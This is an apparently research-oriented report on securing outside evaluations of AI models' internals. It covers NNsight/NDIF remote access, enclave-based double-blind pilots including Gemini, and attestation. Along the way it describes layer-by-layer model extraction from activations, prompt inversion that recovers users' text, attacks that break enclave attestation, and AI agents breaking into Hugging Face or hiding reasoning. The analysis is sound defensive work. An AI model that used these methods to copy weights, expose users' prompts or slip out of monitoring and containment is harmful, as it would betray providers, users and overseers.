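An outsider who has the activations from before and after a layer can train a substitute for that layer without working backwards through the rest of the model. Each token gives one example of the layer's input and output to train on. The outsider can do this for each layer separately. This is an inference from how the models are built, and neither Carlini and colleagues nor Khilar tested it.

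A rough count suggests that getting enough data would not be the main obstacle. Llama 3 8B, an open model with a width of 4,096, has about 220 million weights in each layer. Each token yields 4,096 output numbers, so 54,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, yield as many numbers as the layer has weights. Fitting a real layer would take considerably more text, but an evaluation can easily run that much. Khilar's result gives the provider little protection, because a thief doesn't need any weights that never affect what the model does with ordinary text.

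The closest demonstration involves embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search and give those vectors directly to customers. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes using such vectors to train copies of commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300 before tax. Cohere's was easier to copy, probably because it was built on a variant of a known open model that the copy also started from. The experiment supports the idea that vectors are good training data for a copy, but it used only the models' final output and did not reconstruct individual layers.

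### How far this is from a full copy

To copy a whole language model this way, an outsider would need precise activations from every layer for a large and varied body of text. Each copied layer would be slightly wrong, and its errors would feed into the next. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports a similar problem with deeper networks in a different attack, which recovers the weights of image-recognition networks layer by layer from measurements of a chip's power use. Recovering an 11-layer network took 20,000 measurements. An attempt on a 21-layer network stalled partway, after 200,000 measurements and at a cost of over $5,000. The recovered layers still made it cheaper to train an equivalent model, so even a partial leak can help a competitor.

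Providers already face a simpler kind of copying called distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through automated queries. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extraction attacks are a greater danger than distillation. Activations probably make copying easier, since each token comes with thousands of numbers, but the papers discussed here don't measure by how much.

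Letting evaluators change activations would add to the risk. Older attacks recovered small networks almost exactly, but they required the attacker to feed in arbitrary numbers, and a language model accepts only tokens. An evaluator who can overwrite the activations entering a layer and read its output can supply those numbers. The older attacks still wouldn't work unchanged on a modern layer, which is far larger and more complicated than the networks they were designed for.

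A single probe score reveals much less than an activation vector, but each additional score can reveal more. Each score from a linear probe gives one equation about the vector. The example vector in the first section had three numbers, and probes with the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would return them. For a real model, an evaluator can reconstruct the whole vector by running as many different probes on the same prompt as the vector has numbers.

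Returning only "flag" or "pass" slows this down, but an evaluator who can rerun the probe with different thresholds can still narrow down the score, much as Carlini and colleagues did with the bias. So limits on what leaves an enclave have to cover the number of probes and thresholds as well as the amount of data.

### Recovering what users typed

Activations can also expose a model's users. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider a dishonest safety auditor who is allowed to read activations, stores them, and later works out users' prompts from them.

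Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the deeper layers of a standard language model generally retain a prompt's exact wording. Two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors. Some weight settings would give two prompts the same vector, but random initialization has zero probability of producing such settings, and ordinary training doesn't lead to them. An engineer could still deliberately create an exception, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

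A set of activations therefore corresponds to only one prompt. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the remaining difficulty is computing that prompt efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues recover it one token at a time, which is possible because the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. Their program tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 attempts, and in practice far fewer, because the program uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

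On GPT-2 Small, the program recovered every token of 100 prompts, 20 tokens each, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The program also made no errors on ten-token prompts with compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering a prompt needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position in a layer. The final vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they have no efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector. An evaluator without the weights could in theory submit guesses through the provider's interface and compare the returned activations with those of the unknown prompt. This might take tens of thousands of queries per token, which a provider should notice.

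Other methods are faster or need less access:

- Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, adjust the guesses for all tokens at once. They tested this on patients' questions to doctors, averaging 112 tokens. For six Qwen models with up to 30 billion weights, over 99% of the tokens they recovered were correct. The attacker has the weights.
- *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) covers an attacker who intercepts activations on their way between machines that share a model. A second language model suggests likely next words, which helps the reconstruction.
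- Dong and colleagues also attack models without having the weights. They send their own texts to the model, collect the activations, and train a translator from activations back to text.

An evaluator with read access could collect everything that the last of these attacks requires. On prompts of about a thousand tokens, the attack scored 81.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many recovered tokens are right with how many of the original tokens are found. With the weights, Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model with a score of 86.88. The attack is harder at deeper layers. In their tests on short prompts with Llama 2, the share recovered word for word fell from 53% at layer 2 to 4% at layer 32, the last. Even there, the recovered texts had much of the original wording.

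Adding random noise to the activations or setting some of them to zero did little to stop the attack by Fan and colleagues. They propose adding noise in the directions that most distort a reconstruction. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) instead uses small trained components that suppress private information, and reports strong protection with little loss of quality. Dong and colleagues tested four simpler defences, including coarser rounding and noise. Each either failed to stop the attack that doesn't use the model's weights or badly damaged the model's performance. These defences are meant to keep the model's answers useful, but an evaluator also needs probes to keep working, and a component that removes private information might remove the information a probe is meant to detect.

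A provider that hands over raw activations from live traffic is therefore handing over something close to the conversations themselves, including any hidden instructions that the provider or deployer places before the user's message. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that activations should fall under the same data-protection duties as the prompts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data, but they point out that this argument concerned training data and didn't address activations. They cite no ruling that adopts their reading.

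The privacy problem mostly disappears when evaluators write the test prompts themselves, since they already know the text. For live traffic, running the probe next to the model and releasing only scores is safer, preferably with the scores combined over many conversations. One score can't contain a whole prompt, but it can still be sensitive if it is attached to a name, for instance when a probe flags someone's message as a request for help with a cyberattack.

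### How RUSI rates the risks

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) ranks threats to remote evaluations by the skill an attacker would need. It places systematic querying of the evaluation interface at the lowest level, within reach of hobby hackers, and says this works especially well when the interface gives detailed answers and doesn't strictly limit the number of queries. It reserves the highest level for attacks such as measuring a chip's power use or timing. The few dollars Carlini and colleagues spent on their attack fits the low ranking for querying, although designing the attack took much more skill than running it.

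The RUSI paper goes further and presents an Access–Risk Matrix. Hurel and colleagues developed it through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and through individual consultations. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier AI companies. Google supported the project, though the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

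The matrix has seven categories of risk and one possible outcome, weaponisation, which means using the model to cause real harm. A "high" rating means that the type of access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that an attack would be significantly harder without it. These are the ratings for querying a model, reading its internals and changing them:

| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals |
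|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: obtaining a working copy | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation: altering the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak: getting past the safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure of sensitive information | Low | High | Medium |
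| Credential compromise: misuse of stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence: access that outlasts permission | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that access to change a model's internals carries the highest overall risk, because it lets an attacker tamper with the model directly. Querying and access to evaluation results carry the lowest, though no type of access is risk-free. They cite the 2024 extraction as evidence for rating the risk of theft through querying as medium.

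The matrix's high ratings for reading internals may not apply to activations alone, because that row also covers weights. Its theft rating is based mainly on the risk that someone could copy the weights directly. Its examples of accidental exposure include leaks of the model's design and a weight file left in badly configured cloud storage. An evaluator who runs one probe and receives its scores never holds a weight file, so that arrangement would deserve a lower theft rating, though bulk access to raw activations from every layer might deserve the high one.

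The matrix also has no category for user privacy, although there is much stronger evidence that prompts can be recovered from activations than that a model can be rebuilt from them. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "merely indicative" and say they could change with context, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. A provider that cited the matrix's "high" rating to refuse a request for probe scores would be relying on a rating made for much broader access.

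## The National Deep Inference Fabric: running research code on a hosted model

Researchers can already read and change the activations of a large open model without holding its weights. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of graphics memory to run, which few university labs have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service at Northeastern University in Boston, keeps open models loaded on shared machines and runs researchers' code inside them. Researchers write the code with NNsight, a free Python library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the service and the library.

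The arrangement is close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run nearly any process on a model but can't take a copy away. NDIF shows that this works technically, though only for models whose weights are already public.

### Reading an activation and replacing one

An NNsight request names a point in the model and states what to do there. This one reads the output of a layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

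```
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with model.trace("My neighbour keeps bees", remote=True):
    reading = model.model.layers[15].output.save()
```

The first line fetches a skeleton of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. NNsight sends the indented line to NDIF rather than running it on the researcher's computer, and the model on NDIF starts to process the prompt. Layer numbers start at 0, so the line takes the output of the sixteenth layer once that layer finishes. This output is one vector of 4,096 numbers per token. `save` marks it for return to the researcher, and the server discards any values that the request doesn't save.

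The researcher could also apply a probe inside the indented block and save only its score, so that a few bytes leave the server instead of megabytes.

To replace an activation, the researcher assigns a new value to it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with two unfinished sentences about where the Colosseum and the Louvre are. Llama 3.1 8B processes both together. At layer 5, the request copies the vector at the end of "Colosseum" over the vector at the end of "Louvre". Slightly simplified, the line that does this is:

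```
layer.output[1, 6] = layer.output[0, 5]
```

The right-hand side reads token 5 of the first sentence, and the left-hand side overwrites token 6 of the second. The remaining layers use the altered vector, and the model places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Researchers use this technique, activation patching, to find which layers and tokens carry a piece of information. A much smaller edit, setting three numbers inside one layer to 10, made the same model continue "The truth is the" with "lie".

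Neither edit lasts beyond the request, so the next user gets the original model.

### From a graph of operations to running code

In the 2024 design, NNsight turned each request into a graph, a set of operations with arrows showing which results each one needs. The model's own computation is also a graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an arrow that takes a value from the model into the user's graph a getter, and an arrow that takes a value back into the model a setter. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a request can't, for example, use the output of layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. NNsight sent the graph to the server as text, and the server carried out each operation when the model reached the right point.

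Reading a value requires only getters and replacing one requires a setter, so a provider could grant read access without write access by rejecting every graph that contains a setter. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues don't propose this.

NDIF has since replaced the graph. According to NDIF's guide to *nnsight*, the library now captures the researcher's Python code and runs it alongside the model. When the code needs a layer's output, it pauses until the model has computed that layer. The ban on loops has been replaced by a requirement to read layers in the order the model computes them. Code that reads layer 2 after layer 5 fails because the model has already passed layer 2. Version 0.8.4, which NDIF published in November 2026, works this way.

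Code of this kind is easier to write but probably harder to restrict. The graph's operations came mainly from a known list, including 217 basic ones from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. A Python program can in principle do anything, such as opening files or contacting other computers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote that Garçon, a system Anthropic built for its own researchers, runs arbitrary code, so users can't safely share a model and each needs a separate, expensive copy. NDIF's documentation from January 2026 has a section on a whitelist of Python modules for remote requests, so the server presumably accepts only code that relies on approved libraries.

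In the 2024 design, users also work with a copy of the weights and can't alter the originals. They need permission from the model's developer, which NDIF checks through Hugging Face, the site that distributes the model files. These rules protect users from one another and help NDIF comply with the developers' licences, but NDIF didn't design them to keep a model secret.

### Who runs the service, and what it hosts

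The computer scientist David Bau directs NDIF, which receives a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and uses Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Anyone can install NNsight on their own machines. Access to the NSF-funded hardware is free but limited to research and educational users who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's page *The Fabric*.

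The service is small by commercial standards. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists 32 GPUs: eight H200s in one machine and 24 older A40s spread evenly across six others. It marks two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, as "hot". Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, are "warm", which presumably means NDIF loads them on request. The two warm models need roughly 810 and 670 gigabytes of graphics memory at their usual precision. The H200 machine has about 1,130 gigabytes, so it can hold only one of these models at a time.

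According to the same page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight. This figure doesn't measure how much researchers use the remote service, because NNsight also works without it.

All users of a model share one loaded copy. In the 2024 version, their requests waited in a queue and ran one after another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 people sending short requests to Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and individual waits became less predictable. The team planned to combine several users' requests in a single run of the model. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) describes a status display, added in January, that still shows a remote request as queued before it runs.

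Sharing a copy mainly saves loading time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how long it took to prepare a model and then run activation patching on 32 examples, first on a machine reserved for the researcher and then through NDIF:

| Model | Preparing, own machine | Preparing, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
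| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

Running code remotely adds less than a second of communication time, which matters little for a large model. For bulk extraction, *vLLM-Lens* was 10.6 times as fast as NNsight 0.6.3 in a test of local use, though a faster version of NNsight was in development.

Petals, another system for sharing large models, sends activations to the user's computer, which edits them and sends them back. NDIF sends the user's code to the model instead. In a comparison, the two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because the activations never left the server. A closed provider would want to keep activations on its own machines for secrecy, and this result suggests that doing so also makes experiments faster.

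### What a closed provider would have to add

NDIF has never had to keep a model's weights secret. Anyone with enough storage can download Llama 3.1 405B, so a user would gain nothing by extracting its weights through NDIF.

One example in the 2024 paper trains a small linear model on NDIF's machines to predict the output of layer 1 of Llama 3.1 405B from the output of layer 0. This is a crude form of copying a model layer by layer. A linear model is too simple to replace a real layer, but a user could substitute a larger network in the same few lines of code. Such copying is harmless on an open model, but a closed provider would have to distinguish it from the training of an ordinary probe, which looks much the same.

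NDIF's users also have to trust its operator, because the service doesn't attest that results came from the model they named. They have little reason to worry, since a sceptical user with enough hardware can download the same weights and repeat the experiment. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model, so they would need attestation or some other proof of which model produced the results.

Bau (2024) argued in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that closed providers could adopt the same interface if they limited how much data may leave the server. Researchers can do most of their analysis on the server, so they need to download very little. With a low enough limit, stealing a very large model would take all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years, and a watchful operator would notice. For example, with a combined limit of one gigabyte a day, a model the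 size of Llama 3.1 405B would take over two years to steal.

The limit would work against bulk theft. It would also slow down someone who trained a full-size copy on the server, because the copy would be about as large as the original. But it would do little to protect small secrets such as a model's width or a customer's prompt, so a provider would also need rules about what a request may return.

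Bau also proposed neutral hosts. A company that builds products on someone else's model may not want to give its training data to the model's developer, who could become a competitor. A third party with no products of its own could hold both the company's data and the developer's weights, and Bau suggested that the NSF service could be the first such host. This would require a closed provider to let its weights leave its own machines, which is a bigger step than running NNsight in-house.

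Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also encouraged commercial providers to adopt their approach, which they considered technically feasible without revealing the weights. But NDIF lists only open models, and its website still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as offering only black-box access. At least one closed provider, Anthropic, has had a remote interface to its models' internals, called Garçon, since 2021. Anthropic built it for staff who were already allowed to see those internals, so opening a similar system to outsiders would require new restrictions and a reason to take the risk.

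### Open models as a substitute

Researchers who can't get access to a closed model can study an open one instead. They don't need an agreement with the provider, and they don't need attestation if they run the model themselves. They can also publish their data for others to check. For these reasons, much of the evidence about what activations reveal, including AuditBench, comes from open models.

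In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. The best closed models scored higher than the best open ones, and most researchers were studying much weaker models than either. The team examined 184 papers on the internals of open models, and 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

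NDIF was supposed to narrow this gap, but the models featured on its home page are now about two years old. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Researchers who have the hardware can run NNsight on newer models.

Some kinds of findings carry over to closed models better than others, and methods carry over best. Someone who has learned to train a good deception probe on Llama could repeat the procedure on Claude, given access to Claude's activations. The trained probe itself generally won't work, because unrelated models have vectors of different lengths, and the same direction can mean different things in each. Tsatsos's probes did still work on some later models, but those were descendants of the original ones.

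Findings about behaviour are less certain to carry over. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue for studying the largest models directly, partly because some abilities appear only in them. AISI found that recent models had become better at solving hard problems without visible reasoning, so a 2024 model may be a poor guide to that ability. An experiment on Llama also can't show whether a particular Claude model suspected a test, or what OpenAI's agents were responding to when they broke into Hugging Face. Answering those questions requires activations from the models involved.

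A provider could give outsiders access to a model's internals by publishing its weights, but it couldn't reverse that decision. Bau gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to produce sexual abuse images of children. Its developer, Stability AI, had no practical way to stop them because so many people had copies. A provider that hosts the model can withdraw access from one user or shut down the service.

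## Evaluations in which neither side saw the other's data

NDIF's operator holds the models and receives the researchers' prompts, so it could look at both. That would be a problem for an evaluator of a closed model, because test questions that reach the provider may end up in training data, and later models may do well simply because they have seen the questions. The provider doesn't want the evaluator to have the weights. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), high-stakes outside evaluations have usually required one side to concede.

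Two pilots, in 2024 and 2026, put the model and the questions into an enclave instead. Both used PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets people run code on data they can't see. The pilots returned only the model's answers, or results computed from them, not its activations. They are still the closest precedent for attested probes, because two organisations had to agree on code that would run next to a model's weights.

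### A trial with nothing to hide

In 2024, OpenMined ran a small test with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain that GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

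Each organisation kept its asset on its own server and offered a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks and submitted it with policies on what the code could read, how it could run and what it could return. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the enclave, and the assets travelled to it over encrypted channels. The results went to the researcher who had started the run, and the enclave then shut down.

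With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving a five-row test that contained no secrets. The 28 minutes don't include the time each organisation spent getting permission to take part. Participants also found the process too technically detailed. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without listing the certificates behind it.

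The trial protected the model's weights, but the outside researcher could see its full architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, whose architecture is public. For proprietary models, the team suggested adding NNsight, the library behind NDIF, so that an evaluator could propose an audit without learning the architecture.

### Gemini and the unreleased prompts

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The pilot evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it first. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it next, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

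AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

The partners also wrote a joint technical report. In it, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out seven steps:

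1. The provider gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents a GPU enclave and starts it with PySyft inside. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
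4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the prompts. They can skip this when a standard interface is enough.
5. Each party uploads its code and its secret data. They may black out parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it, or doesn't.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

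Step 6 is difficult because the code can be secret too. The code that runs Gemini reveals how Google designed it, and an evaluator's scoring code may reveal the evaluator's method. The proposed solution relies on both being built from small public operations. A model written in PyTorch is a long sequence of calls to PyTorch's functions. The sequence is secret, but the functions are public, and one that adds two lists of numbers, for example, can't send anything over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code calls only functions from an agreed list. This shows the other party that the code can't send their data away, without revealing what the code does.

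The enclave ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single H100. AVERI encrypted its prompts, then decrypted the outputs and had its staff judge them. So the model's answers left the enclave, although the report's diagram shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator. The report shows that the arrangement ran, but it doesn't give the number of prompts or how long the work took. It also omits Gemini's scores, so it provides no evidence about the model's safety.

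### What AVERI took on trust

The check on hidden code didn't fully work for Gemini because it required Google to run the model using only layers from open-source libraries, which the partners judged too much engineering for the project. Some of Google's own code therefore ran alongside AVERI's prompts. AVERI knew and accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect this code or confine it to the agreed list.

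Google was both the provider and the cloud host, and its service also signed and verified the attestation reports. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. They say an enclave's protection holds unless the cloud host and the chip maker collude. That works well when the host is not a party to the evaluation, but here the host was the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts.

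Another weakness was that nobody outside Google can build an identical copy of the operating system inside the enclave, because each build uses private signing keys. Its source code is open, and outsiders have validated how Google builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from a security company and a provider, explains that reading source code is of limited use if only one party can build the program from it, since that party could add something during the build. If every party can build the program and get the same file, they can detect such additions. Otherwise, they can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or rely on a third party to build it.

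The pilot protected well against accidents, such as prompts that sit in a log and later enter training data. Such accidents are a large part of the problem. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. A determined effort by Google to copy the prompts would have been harder to rule out, so the technical report does not fully support the statement by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts."

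The report also speculates that enclaves could help contain advanced models during tests. If a model tried to change its own weights or the software around it, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems too optimistic, because the hash normally describes software as it was loaded. The report itself gives the example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the enclave has issued its signed hash.

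According to the report, the bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, more than computing costs. Paperwork and people were also the main constraint in 2024. The report puts the slowdown from GPU enclaves at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, and the partners didn't measure the slowdown on Gemini. They also haven't tried the method on a model that needs many GPUs. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could leak information about a model.

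### Attestable Audits

Neither pilot let customers check that they were using the model the evaluators had tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype built at the University of Cambridge that allows this check in three steps.

In the optional first step, an enclave compresses the provider's model to fit on the available hardware, then publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.

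In the audit, the provider sends an encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox and produces one aggregate result. It then signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and data. The statement goes into a public registry that nobody should be able to alter unnoticed.

Finally, customers use the model through another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the registry and won't start if it doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A customer who gets a harmful answer could show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

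An audit of a compressed model may not hold for the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit the compressed version and deploy the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation. But in their own tests, the compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The signed statement shows where the compressed model came from, but it can't show that the two models behave alike. Their activations would also differ.

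They measured costs with 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks. The enclave was a type offered by Amazon that had no GPU, so they compared it with ordinary processors as well as with a GPU:

| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
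| No enclave, one L40S GPU, uncompressed model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the model in the enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same number of cores without an enclave, and 1.9 times as much as running it on a machine with the same hourly price. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. Most of the extra cost arose because Amazon's enclaves need a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave.

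The summary of *Attestable Audits* also gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this is the ratio for four CPU cores without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Nearly all of the difference comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor, so neither ratio is a good guide to the cost of an enclave on a modern GPU. Schnabl and colleagues didn't build a version with GPU enclaves, but they expect its overhead to be as small as five times.

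### Attacks on enclaves

All of these designs rely on the chip maker's signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracted such keys. It needed physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek reports, and equipment costing under $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), it worked against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies behind most protected virtual machines, and in some cases yielded attestation keys from fully updated machines. The researchers also showed that someone with those keys could defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads outside any enclave.

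The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the researchers forged an Intel attestation report that contained nonsensical measurements but still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. A provider that releases its decryption key to any machine whose report passes verification could therefore send the key to a machine with no enclave.

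Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix, and according to the forum post, Intel couldn't repair the affected part of its chips through an update anyway. So anyone relying on these chips has to consider who can physically reach them.

In the Gemini pilot, Google ran the machines. Its weights were already in its own data centres, so the pilot created no new way to lose them, and the remaining risk fell on the evaluators. A provider that sent its weights to machines run by someone else would bear this risk itself. It could reduce the risk by releasing keys only to particular chips in buildings it trusts, since attestation reports identify the chip.

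Other attacks need no access to the hardware, only control of the host's software, which any cloud company has. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists several. CacheWarp (2023) defeated the integrity protection of AMD's enclaves, and Heckler and TDXdown (2024) affected Intel's. HyperTheft (2024) is the most worrying for AI companies because it extracted a model's weights through a side channel, the indirect traces a computation leaves behind. Updates can repair some such flaws, so a provider should check the version number in each report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the provider should also withdraw decryption rights from retired enclaves, so that an attacker can't bring back an old version with a known flaw.

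Four weeks before the *TEE.fail* disclosure, ANSSI concluded that confidential computing doesn't protect well enough against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. It observed that no product of this kind has a formal security certification. Vendors don't claim to prevent several kinds of side-channel attack. ANSSI still recommends protected virtual machines as an extra layer, because they make many attacks harder. But it advises customers who regard their cloud host as a possible attacker to move to a host they trust, or to use their own hardware in a controlled building.

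For models with dangerous capabilities, RAND's security recommendations, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, call for enclaves protected against physical attacks. Going by the vendors' replies, the Intel and AMD chips don't have this protection, so a provider would have to add it with locks, guards and cameras.

Attestation from a machine in the provider's own building is good evidence against mistakes, such as loading the wrong version of a model, but weaker evidence against a provider willing to cheat. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which report to believe. This would make a result harder to fake, but it would put the weights and test data at greater risk, because compromising any one enclave could leak them.

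### What would have to change to return activations

Trask, Messing and colleagues list steering and probing activations among the reasons evaluators ask for a model's weights. In their experience, usually only people with close ties to a provider, such as its employees, get that level of access. A pilot like theirs could in principle provide a probe's scores instead of the weights, because PySyft runs any code both sides approve, which could include a probe.

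The software that runs the model would first have to expose the model's internals. Google served Gemini inside the enclave through its own model server, which took prompts and returned text. An evaluator's code would need a way to request the output of a given layer, as NNsight allows on open models. Google would also have to decide how much of the architecture to reveal. The evaluator could avoid asking for the model's width by submitting labelled examples and code to train the probe inside the enclave. The code can look up the length of the vectors when it runs, so the evaluator need not see it.

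The code that Google couldn't open to inspection would matter more in an evaluation of activations. AVERI could read each answer it received and compare it with the public version of Gemini's answer, but it couldn't check a vector of several thousand numbers that way. If closed code passes that vector to the probe, the evaluator has to trust that the model computed it for that prompt. Google would need either to rebuild that part of the software from inspectable layers or to let someone independent read the code.

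Controlling the results would be harder still. The list of permitted functions stops hidden code from contacting the network, but it doesn't limit what the code puts into its official result. This hardly mattered to Google in the pilot, because the result consisted of answers that any paying customer could get. With activations, the result may itself be what the provider wants to keep secret. For example, a hidden program restricted to multiplication and addition can return an entire vector by multiplying it by one.

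Google couldn't catch this by looking at the output either. Only AVERI could decrypt the results, a necessary restriction because answers can reveal the questions. The limits would therefore have to be enforced by code that both sides have read and that runs after the evaluator's hidden code. That code could allow one rounded score per prompt, or only an average over the whole test set, and cap the number of probes. It would also have to count probes across runs. The pilots' enclaves shut down after each evaluation and kept nothing, so the count would restart at zero when an evaluator returned with new probes, unless the provider kept a record outside the enclave.

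## Pour Demain's design for reading activations inside an enclave

The Gemini pilot gave evaluators a model's answers but not its activations. Pour Demain, a nonprofit AI policy think tank in Brussels, has designed a system that would also give them results computed from the activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, its abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, outlines the design. An enclave holds the model and the evaluator's tests, a standard interface lets the tests examine the model's computation, and a filter controls what leaves the enclave.

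Pour Demain calls this "de facto glass-box" evaluation. It is narrower than the de facto white-box access Casper and colleagues described, because the evaluator can use only the functions the interface offers.

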